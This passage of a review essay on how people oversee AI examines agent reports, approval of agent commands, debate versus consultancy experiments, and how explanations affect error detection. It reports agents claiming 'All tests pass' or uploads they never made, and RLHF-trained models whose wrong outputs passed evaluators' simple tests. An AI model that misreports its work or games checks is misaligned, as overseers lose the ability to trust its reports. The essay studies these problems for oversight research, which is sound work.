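False claims are a more serious problem for an overseer. One agent ended its report with "All tests pass", although it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another report included a claim that the agent had uploaded its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no upload. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action for 63 of them. The sample excluded claims that simple rules could match to the log, so this is not the rate for reports in general. An AI checker accepted 37 of the 63 unsupported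 claims, so an overseer who relied on a similar checker would have missed most of them.

Agents dropped on average 28% of their planned steps, so a plan is an unreliable record of what an agent did. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and found that they often treated the plan as a faithful account of the agent's work. Developers who do this can approve steps the agent never carried out.

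Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of .55). Part of this pattern follows from their formula, which subtracts a report's similarity to the log from its similarity to the plan. If the log contains every planned step in order, it also contains anything the report shares with the plan, so the result cannot be positive. The correlation therefore overstates the evidence that reports drift towards abandoned plans.

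### Approving actions and opening logs

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

Most requests are probably harmless, so even careful reviewers would approve them, and a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command in a test with 1,053 paid testers. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits the approval fatigue described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. An automatic filter blocked 89% of the same commands.

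Anthropic published these figures to support making the filter the default. Bad commands in the test environment could not harm the testers' own projects, so the testers may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the filter or the testers blocked in this test. Still, a detection rate near 14% is very low for an obvious danger.

People who readily approve commands may still supervise in other ways. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes usage data in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted agents in 4.5% of turns and objected to their output in another 45.7%, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. These objections suggest that people question results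 far more readily than individual commands, though the users were developers who had agreed to publish their sessions and may not be typical.

In a survey of 203 developers, 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Code review can miss dangerous actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Only 20% of all the developers surveyed said they logged or audited the agent's actions.

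*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners and found that 67% checked reasoning traces or logs to understand an agent's work. But 42% sometimes stopped reading its reasoning early or skipped it because of time, fatigue or too much information. The 67% is compatible with the other survey's 20%, because a person can glance at a log during a task without auditing it afterwards. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely followed an agent as it worked, and those who looked at its log mostly skimmed it. All these figures are self-reported, so they don't measure how often people actually opened a log or how much of it they read.

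### Long logs and short reports

Suppose an agent takes 60 actions and one of them is wrong. An overseer who reads 12 log entries chosen at random has a one in five chance of seeing the mistake, and must then recognise it. An overseer who reads a report covering four actions will see the mistake only if it is among those four. An overseer who reads the whole log will certainly see the wrong action, but will use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

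In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, several participants checked the log only when something in the final answer seemed wrong. People who do this can catch an absurd price but would miss a plausible estimate, like the youth ticket price that the agent made up. A summary of the log has a similar weakness, because whoever writes it must decide in advance which details matter. For example, "Found the ticket prices" is a natural summary of several steps, but it leaves out the agent's guess.

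People who skip reading logs still have reasons to want them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% of those who answered questions about permissions wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity. If a file disappears, a developer can search that record for the command that deleted it. This is much easier than reading every entry to check for problems, but it helps only after the damage has happened.

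A complete log records only what the agent did. In most of the failed attempts to list tuna appetizers, the agent never scrolled down to the website's appetizer section. No entry in the log was wrong, so a person could have read every line and still not known that recipes were missing. Participants in the later studies asked for this kind of information, including which sources the agent had not consulted and what it had looked for but not found. The list of assumptions supplied some of this information, and two people used the list to find errors.

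## Arguments for both answers

An overseer who cannot check an answer may still be able to judge an argument about it. A single argument leaves out whatever counts against its conclusion, so researchers have proposed letting the overseer hear the other side. In the best-known version, debate (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and the overseer, usually called the judge, decides which is right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that debate works only if true arguments are systematically more persuasive to the judge than false ones.

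Researchers compare debate with formats that have a single adviser:

| Format | Who argues | Accuracy of a judge who always agrees with the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two advisers, one for each answer | Not applicable |
| Consultancy | One adviser, told to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise | 50% |
| Open consultancy | One adviser, for the answer it believes | The adviser's own accuracy |

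Consultancy is easy to beat because a judge who agrees with the adviser does no better than tossing a coin. An AI system that is usually right is much harder to beat. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a scalable oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

### Debates about a hidden text

Early experiments used hard reading-comprehension questions about long stories. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer them. Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read a story that the judge could not see, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and also found that debate helped, and that it helped more when they optimised the debaters to be persuasive. But in consultancy, more capable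 advisers got judges to agree with them more often, which made the judges less accurate.

Much of this success seems to depend on the judge not seeing the story. An adviser arguing for a wrong answer can avoid the passage that refutes it, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges in Michael's consultancies often erred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote that passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text too, which suggests that some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than weighing arguments.

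### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues compared two-sided arguments with open consultancy. They gave 192 people four questions each, with two possible answers per question, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model, GPT-3.5, had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew that it was right most of the time.

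Participants first guessed the answer alone, then questioned the model without using any other source. The instructions suggested ways to cross-examine it, such as restarting the conversation and rephrasing a question. Before the conversation, half the participants read two arguments the model had written, one for each answer.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People's first guesses | 55% |
| After questioning the model | 69% |
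| After reading both arguments and questioning the model | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

People who didn't see the arguments did reliably worse than if they had copied the model's answers (p = .003). Those who saw them came close to the model's accuracy, but the researchers found no reliable overall benefit from reading the arguments.

The arguments did help when the model was wrong. Each of the 192 participants had one such question, and 72 (38%) answered it correctly. In an unplanned analysis, people who had read both arguments were correct more often (p < .001). If the researchers used a standard test to compare the two percentages, that p-value requires a gap of at least about 23 points, for example 26% against 49%.

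A gain of 23 points on a quarter of the questions would raise overall accuracy by almost six points, but the groups differed by only four. The arguments may therefore have lowered people's accuracy by about two points on the questions the model got right. Recchia and colleagues detected no such drop, though one that small would be hard to detect with roughly 290 answers per group.

Reading both arguments also made people more cautious about the model. The odds they gave to its answer rose about threefold during the task, compared with fivefold for people who hadn't read them. General caution can't explain the whole result, because it would have lowered overall accuracy when the model was usually right.

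The researchers also read the 72 conversations that ended well despite the model's earlier mistake. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 had switched to supporting the right answer. Another 12 involved slips, prior knowledge, an outside source or no useful information at all. In the remaining 40, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. So people overcame the model's mistake through their own questioning only about one time in five. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

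### Twenty minutes of research per answer

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and let them search the web. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each, in similar fields, over several weeks. Participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and its argument, and then researched the question for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw GPT-4's suggestions of what to investigate, such as the exact meaning of the Lojban word "klaku" in a sentence about crying at a funeral.

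People with the suggestions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without them (p = .19). After about 16 hours of research each, they did no better than someone who copied GPT-4's answers. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help. Among the first 67 participants, those with suggestions did reliably worse, but this difference disappeared among the other 39, who earned a $15 bonus for most correct answers.

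Ten more people did the research without any AI help. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. These ten were not part of the randomised comparison, but the pattern suggests that seeing GPT-4's answer moved both good and bad researchers' scores closer to GPT-4's accuracy.

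Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, suggesting that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims.

Some increase in confidence would be reasonable. Suppose an argument makes five claims, all true if the answer is right and exactly one false if it is wrong. A person who starts out 75% confident, checks two claims at random and finds both true should now be more confident:

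0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 83%

The 0.6 is the chance that both claims are true when the answer is wrong. But in the other 40% of wrong answers, the person would find the false claim and reject the answer. Average confidence in wrong answers should then fall to 50% (0.6 × 83%), but in the study it rose. People evidently found the flaws less often than this simple calculation predicts, either because they looked for evidence supporting the answer or because the flaws were too hard for them to recognise. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to do their research before seeing the answer.

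### When people already know the answer

An influential earlier experiment, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, was more encouraging. People who talked to a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than people working alone or the model by itself. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the model contributed to the improvement.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found a different pattern for MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. People who answered correctly had sent fewer messages than those who answered incorrectly, 4.5 on average compared with 5.6 (p = .013), and people were most accurate when they sent none. The pattern appeared again in a replication with a stronger model. The conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), suggests that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model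 on the rest.

This strategy can score higher than both the person and the model without anyone spotting a flaw in an argument. For example, a model might get 65 of 100 four-option questions right, while the person knows 30 answers, including 10 that the model gets wrong, and guesses the rest.

| Who answers | Questions right |
|---|---|
| The person alone | 30 known + about 17 guessed = 47 |
| The model alone | 20 that the person knows + 45 others = 65 |
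| The person on known questions, the model on the rest | 30 + 45 = 75 |

The ten extra correct answers all come from questions that the person can answer and the model gets wrong. If a better model got only one of the 30 questions the person knows wrong, the same strategy would add only one correct answer. The strategy would therefore stop working just as the model became too capable for people to check.

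The short conversations are only indirect evidence for this account. People probably ask more about harder questions, and they would get those wrong more often whatever strategy they used. The account also does not cover Bowman's other task, where people answered questions about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. The number of messages made no difference in that task, and people working with the model still did better than the model alone. They may have contributed reading skills that the model lacked.

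### Debates with people who start out wrong

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues reported experiments on judges who already held a belief. They asked 507 people about scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. About half believed the correct general statement beforehand and half the incorrect one. The people's beliefs were their own, but the researchers instructed AI judges to hold one or the other.

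In the main comparison, each person chose between two more specific statements, then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that argued for an assigned statement. Each person then chose again. The counts below come from the published percentages. The AI judge is Claude Sonnet 4 with planted beliefs.

| Judge and format | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Accuracy before and after |
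|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 41% → 58% |
| People, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) | 51% → 49% |
| AI judge, debate | 25 of 189 (13%) | 31 of 207 (15%) | 52% → 51% |
| AI judge, consultancy | 43 of 194 (22%) | 57 of 206 (28%) | 52% → 48% |

People who heard a single adviser switched from wrong answers to right ones about as often as from right to wrong. People who heard a debate corrected mistakes much more often than they abandoned right answers, and their improvement was statistically significant (p = .028). Yet confidence rose more with a single adviser, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, than with a debate, where it rose from 58 to 68.

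Debate mostly pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its planted belief. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when that belief was correct and fell from 13% to 8% when it was incorrect. But debate improved the accuracy of two other AI judges with planted beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50% to 60%) and GPT-4o (from 54% to 61%), so the title is too sweeping. The AI judges also had instructions to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it for strong reasons. A judge that kept its belief may have been following those instructions, which makes the comparison with people weak.

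The human result has limits too. By a rough calculation, accuracy was not reliably higher after debate (58%) than after consultancy (49%), although the two groups' changes in accuracy did differ (p of about .03, uncorrected for multiple tests). Also, every correct general belief was that scientists had achieved or were developing something, and every incorrect one denied it. For example, the honest debater could name Concorde, while the opponent had to argue that no working supersonic airliner existed. Overseers often face the reverse problem, an AI system that confidently cites something that does not exist, and debate might help less there.

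### Information or more to read

A second argument can help by supplying evidence that the first left out, as when a debater quotes a story that the overseer can't see, or by pointing out a flaw that the overseer can check. If it does neither, it mostly gives the overseer more to read, as the long debate display in the fact-checking experiment may have done.

An overseer also learns nothing from the mere existence of an opposing argument if the AI had to write it regardless of which side is right. The overseer must judge the argument's quality, and a capable model can argue well for a false answer. A critic that is free to agree gives the overseer more information, because its objection is itself a sign that something may be wrong.

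Elasky and colleagues tested such critics with AI judges on programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed how often they rejected right ones. A useful critique might supply an input that makes a program fail. Critics did not help in the other two pairings, where they were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judges tended to treat their objections as evidence without checking them.

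A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The experiment did not test whether people respond similarly. If they do, an overseer may do better with one specific objection than with a long debate.

### How the balance depends on the AI's error rate

Arguments for both answers can help an overseer correct mistakes, but they can also make the overseer doubt correct answers. In a 2024 study with AI judges, Kenton and colleagues found both effects when they compared open consultancy with a debate that included the AI's preferred answer. Si and colleagues found the same trade-off with people in their fact-checking experiment. Arguments for and against raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the AI was wrong but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the AI was right. Part of this loss probably comes from hiding the AI's verdict. Recchia's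 participants could still ask the model which answer it preferred after reading both arguments, which may be why they lost so little accuracy.

Let e be the share of answers the AI gets wrong, and suppose people respond as they did in this experiment. Their expected accuracy is:

with one argument: 87(1 − e) + 35e

with both arguments: 73(1 − e) + 56e

The two are equal when 14(1 − e) = 21e, so e = 40%.

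| Share of AI answers that are wrong | One argument | Both arguments | The AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 71% | 90% |
| 22% (as in the experiment) | 76% | 69% | 78% |
| 40% | 66% | 66% | 60% |
| 50% | 61% | 65% | 50% |

Showing arguments for both answers is better for overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than 40% of the time. The threshold in the exam-answer experiment is similar, about 36%. Experiments in which half the answers are wrong therefore make two-sided arguments look more useful than they would be with an AI that is usually right.

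Showing both arguments can be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. Among 1,000 answers with a 10% error rate, it would catch 21 more errors but lead people to reject 126 more correct answers, so accepting a wrong answer would have to be more than six times as harmful as rejecting a right one. At a 1% error rate, it would catch about two more errors and lead people to reject about 139 more correct answers, which raises the threshold to 66 times.

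## Why extra information helps in some cases and hurts in others

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why extra information helps overseers in some experiments and misleads them in others:

- **Overload:** the information draws attention away from the case itself.
- **Anchoring:** people see the AI's answer before they have a view of their own, and stay close to it.
- **Persuasion:** fluent reasons make people readier to accept any answer, right or wrong.
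- **Cost of checking:** people use information that makes an answer cheap to check, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argued from their mazes, and skip the rest.

The measures from signal detection theory separate some of these:

| Explanation | Sensitivity (d′) | Readiness to accept (c) | What should change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Falls | No fixed direction | Showing less, or pointing to the odd detail |
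| Anchoring | Changes little | Rises | Letting people decide before they see the answer |
| Persuasion | Changes little | Rises | Removing the reasons, or adding reasons for the other side |
| Cost of checking | Rises if checking becomes cheap | Changes little | Making the check easier, or raising the stakes |

Anchoring and persuasion produce the same patterns in the data, so an experiment has to vary the timing or the reasons to tell them apart. The review experiments showed that the effort of checking cannot explain harm by itself.

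### More facts and more confidence

Evidence that extra facts can mislead people predates modern AI. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, a patient's life story in four parts. After each part, they answered the same 25 questions about the patient, each with five options. From the first part to the last, their accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, while their confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

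Paul Slovic found much the same in 1973 with eight experienced horse-race handicappers, who predicted races from 5, 10, 20 and then 40 facts about the horses. On average they became no more accurate with more facts, but their confidence rose steadily.

Accuracy did not fall in either study, so neither shows overload. The facts were about the patient or the horses, and participants had no AI output to accept or reject. Still, the studies suggest that an overseer may feel surer with each added screen of information and stop checking sooner.

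Research on information overload is contested. Jacob Jacoby and colleagues reported in 1974 that shoppers given more product information chose worse but felt better about their choices. J. Edward Russo reanalysed their data in *More Information Is Better* and concluded that more information improved shoppers' choices.

People usually report that a task is easier with explanations, which is the opposite of what we would expect if explanations overloaded them. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), which tested explanations of software that suggests what to try next, people reported less mental demand and effort with explanations than without. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that more explanation generally lowered mental demand in decisions about breast cancer, although it warns that too much detail can add effort.

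The largest differences come from *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023), in which 246 medical students judged whether chest X-rays showed COVID-19.

| Explanation | Median effort (1 to 7) | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 49% | 73 seconds |
| How the model works in general | 5 | 55% | 52 seconds |
| Which part of this X-ray mattered | 2 | 87% | 35 seconds |

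The model was 96% accurate in testing, and Herm does not report results separately for the cases the model got wrong. Students who trusted the marked-up X-ray would have been quick, relaxed and usually right. So when people find a task easier with extra information, it may be because they have stopped checking the model's answers.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They showed people a spin of a rigged wheel of fortune, then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. An AI's answer should influence people's judgments more than a random number does, since it is usually informative.

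Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether delaying the AI's answer weakens its influence. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements. Some people saw the AI's suggestions and explanations immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them.

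| | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion and explanation delayed | 27% | 57% |

The delays recovered less than half of the loss. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people with a delay did worse when the AI was right, scoring about 67% compared with 72% without one.

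The result only partly supports anchoring. Deciding first worked no better than waiting or clicking, so people may just have needed a reason to think. The experiment also cannot show what the explanations contributed, because nobody saw the AI's suggestion without one. It confirms the doubt about effort ratings, because when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they found most difficult.

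### Reasons that make wrong answers convincing

Persuasion should make people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Radiologists did this in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). Those who saw explanations followed 82.1% of the AI's right predictions, compared with 72.4% for those who saw only its score. They performed better overall but caught fewer of the AI's errors, overruling 50.8% of its wrong predictions compared with 57.7%. By the formulas used earlier, sensitivity rose slightly, from 0.79 to 0.94, while the criterion rose from 0.20 to 0.45.

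Training can make a model's wrong answers even more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers reward a model for outputs that win approval from people or from software that imitates them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge outputs from small models before and after this training. In a reading task, 35 people had three minutes to check an answer and its supporting argument against a long story. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run tests on it.

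| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted | Judgements that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate. People approved 14.3 points more of the programs after training, and their mistaken judgements rose by 14.4 points. Let a be the rise in wrong programs accepted and b the rise in right programs rejected, both as shares of all programs. If the share of right programs stayed the same:

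a + b = 14.4

a − b = 14.3

This gives a ≈ 14.4 and b ≈ 0. If people had only become more willing to accept programs in general, they would have rejected fewer right ones. They did not, so they had become worse at telling right programs from wrong ones. For the reading task, the same calculation gives rises of 11 and 8 points in wrong answers accepted. Right answers rejected rose by 5 points in the first case and fell by 1 point in the second.

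Simple checks lose their value once a developer has trained the model to pass them. The students did worse on programs from the trained model even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. People tend to write a few simple tests, and the training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests. One program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set.

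Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll doubt that ordinary training would teach models to mislead people. In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The software that scored the answers had no access to the stories, and under those conditions a model can improve its score only by making its answers sound right.

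The researchers repeated the training for the second row of the table with a newer model and full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, but the model again did not gain reward at the expense of accuracy, so the choice of model also mattered. The researchers did not rerun the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, although the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

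This criticism weakens the claim that standard training teaches models to mislead people. It does not change the finding that evaluators who could consult the story or run the program accepted far more wrong outputs after the model had learned to win approval.

### The experiments side by side

The table compares the main experiments with people from the earlier sections. "Fits" means only that an explanation is compatible with the result.

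| Information added | Wrong outputs | Right outputs | Fits | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a pricing model (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | Smaller corrections | Followed no more closely | Overload | Persuasion |
| The same weights, after people had priced every apartment | No reliable change | Followed slightly more closely | Overload, anchoring | |
| Highlighted words or short reasons (Bansal and colleagues, beer reviews and LSAT) | Accepted more | Accepted more | Persuasion | Cost of checking alone |
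| Route drawn on a hard maze (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Accepted less | Overall accuracy rose | Cost of checking | Persuasion |
| Dashboard or chat about loans (He and colleagues) | Accepted much more | Tended to be accepted more | Persuasion | Anchoring alone, cost of checking alone |
| Heatmaps on X-rays (Jabbour and colleagues) | Slight gain, not reliable | Slight gain | Cost of checking | Overload |
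| Search results and evidence (Jain and colleagues) | No reliable change | Judged better | Cost of checking | Overload |
| Evidence, rationale and verdict (Jain and colleagues) | Judged worse | Judged better | Persuasion, anchoring | Overload |
| Reasoning trace (Palod and colleagues) | Accepted as often | Accepted more | Persuasion, with some useful content | Overload |
| Arithmetic steps as a graph instead of text (Zhou and colleagues) | More errors caught | Too few to tell | Cost of checking, overload | |
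| Redesigned action log (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 13 of 24 caught either way | Two fewer false alarms | Too small to tell | |
| Arguments for both answers (Recchia and colleagues) | More errors caught | Little or no loss | Persuasion, if opposing reasons cancel | Overload |

Only a few of these comparisons can distinguish between the possible causes. The maze comparison does this best, because the drawn route and the list of directions contained the same steps, but only the drawn route reduced overreliance. If anchoring or persuasion were the cause, the two formats should have had the same effect. Overload could explain the difference, since a list takes longer to read, but then people given the list should have done worse than people given no explanation, and the two groups did about equally badly.

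The fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues supports persuasion over overload as the explanation. Overload should have lowered people's sensitivity, but adding a rationale and verdict to the passages hardly changed it and mainly shifted their criterion. Because the rationale and verdict were added together, either could have caused that shift. In the loan experiment, everyone first decided alone and then saw the same predictions, so the explanations must have caused the difference between the groups.

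The apartment results are harder to explain. Asking people for early estimates and showing them the message about the odd layout both seemed to remove the harm, as the overload explanation predicts. But people may instead have borrowed the model's pricing rule, in which case the cause was a broader kind of anchoring, to a rule as well as a number.

None of these experiments measured what people focused on. Asking people to think aloud would be a poor way to find out, because *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) found that thinking aloud can change how they divide their effort. The paper also found that explanations performed differently depending on whether people had to predict the AI's output or make the decision themselves.

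### Transparency in aviation and military systems

Studies of automation in safety-critical work have found more benefit from transparency. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments in which operators saw more or less of an automated system's workings. Operators who saw more tended to perform better and understand the situation better. Seeing more did not increase their workload when they supervised the system or responded to its proposals. Results varied with the task and with how well the display combined the new information with what operators already used.

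*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) suggests why extra information can help. In the experiment, operators directed a group of unmanned vehicles, and a software agent recommended a plan and a backup for each mission. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions. Operators performed better when the agent showed more of its reasoning, and they took no longer.

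The agent made mistakes because it lacked facts that the operators had, such as the commander's intentions. An operator who could see what the agent had considered could notice what was missing. People pricing apartments had no such advantage, because they saw the same eight features as the model. The closest parallel in medicine is the CORONET tool, which did not account for dangers from chemotherapy that the professionals could see.

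The displays also differ. Transparency in this field often means showing where a vehicle will go, how long it will take and how certain the forecast is. This information describes the situation as much as the model, and operators can compare it directly with their goals. With a regression weight, people have to combine it with other numbers before they can learn anything about one apartment.

User training probably explains less of the disagreement. Operators in such studies usually practise with the display first, but the people pricing apartments also practised, and seeing the model's weights still made them worse at catching its mistakes.

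### Pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Working together improved results when people were more accurate than the AI and worsened them when the AI was more accurate. Whether an experiment included explanations made no reliable difference.

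An earlier meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer et al., 2022), addressed the question more directly. It also found no reliable difference in performance between people who saw an AI's predictions with explanations and those who saw the predictions alone.

These averages do not show that explanations have no effect on error detection. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy by 10 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 30 points when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the overall change is:

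0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 0

A meta-analysis of overall accuracy could show no effect even if people were catching far fewer errors. To detect the drop, researchers would have to pool results for right and wrong outputs separately, which requires experiments to report them that way. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues compared also differed in many ways besides their explanations, so the analysis could have missed an effect on overall accuracy too.

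### The "transparency paradox" theory

In January 2026, Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, proposed a mathematical theory of overload. They treat a user's sense of control as a quantity that grows or shrinks over time, with random fluctuations. Its rate of growth depends on the amount of information shown, I, on a scale from 0 to 5:

rate = 0.10 − 0.05 × I − 0.01 × I²

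The rate becomes negative when *I* exceeds about 1.5. The user stops using the AI once their sense of control falls to a certain level. This level is lower for people with more working memory, so they keep using the AI for longer. At *I* = 4, the average user stops after about 25 minutes.

The theory makes testable predictions, and Margondai and Mouloua write that experiments are under way. Their published evidence comes only from simulations in which the users follow the theory's equations. The match between the results and the predictions therefore shows that the program works, but it isn't evidence of how real people behave.

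The claim that a moderate amount of information is best is also an assumption, because the formula for decision quality, 10 × I × e^(−0.04 × I²), rises and then falls by design. With the published values, the formula peaks at about I = 3.5, but the paper's results table shows the peak at 2. The table also lists an average sense of control of 1.27 after ten time units without information, but the theory's equation gives e^(0.10 × 10) = 2.72.

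The studies that the paper cites in support do not show what it reports. It says Buçinca and colleagues found that performance rises and then falls as transparency increases, but they did not vary the amount of explanation in that way and report no such curve. It also says that Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021), in *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!*, studied physicians who scored 55% with general explanations and 81% to 87% with specific ones. That work's abstract describes comparing five kinds of algorithm and mentions no physicians. The figures match those of Herm, whose participants were medical students. The students found every kind of explanation less demanding than no explanation, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that explanations tire people.

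The theory also has trouble explaining the main finding. It predicts that overloaded users accept fewer of the AI's recommendations, but in most of the experiments where extra information did harm, people accepted more of them.

### Scrutiny in everyday conversations

Participants in experiments know that they have to judge the AI's answers. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied what people do when they haven't been told to. They analysed 368,644 cases in which a user replied to a chatbot answer containing a claim or recommendation the user could question. In 28.7% of these replies, users asked the chatbot to support its answer or disputed it. In the rest, they continued without expressing doubt, though some may have checked the answer elsewhere.

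The answers gave users little to check. A detector flagged about 31.9% of them as appealing to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. The detector was right about two-thirds of the time in a small test. After adjustment for that error rate, roughly 16 answers still appealed to authority for every one that included a web address. Such appeals could persuade people without making the answers easier to check.

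Users questioned answers slightly more often when the wording was uncertain. They also questioned and objected to answers with web addresses more often, but this does not show that links make users more careful, because they may get links when they ask about things they already doubt.

Users' scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned at least 71% of answers. This group included 14.0% of conversations about technical help and 5.2% of those about writing. Ease of checking may explain part of that gap, since a user who runs a suggested command can see at once if it fails.

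An AI classifier labelled the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the questions and objections it identified. The transcripts do not show whether the users' doubts were justified, so they cannot be used to measure how often users caught errors. They also do not show whether anyone opened a link. Most users who wanted evidence had no link to open, and those who stayed in the conversation could only ask the assistant that had made the claim.

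## Designing and testing an interface for overseers

Interface designers can ask overseers to judge before they see the AI's answer, put details behind a button, warn them about errors, or change the explanations as their trust rises and falls. Researchers have tried all of these with people, though mostly on quizzes and invented cases.

### Judging before the AI's answer appears

In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people chose the AI's wrong ingredient 64% of the time when they saw its suggestion at once and 48% of the time when they first had to decide, wait or click. The researchers suspect that delaying the suggestion mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking. In the half of participants who enjoy it more, agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 77% to 57%. The drop in the other half, from 50% to 37%, was not reliable. But both halves found the right ingredient about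 three times as often with a delay, so the evidence for a difference between them is weak.

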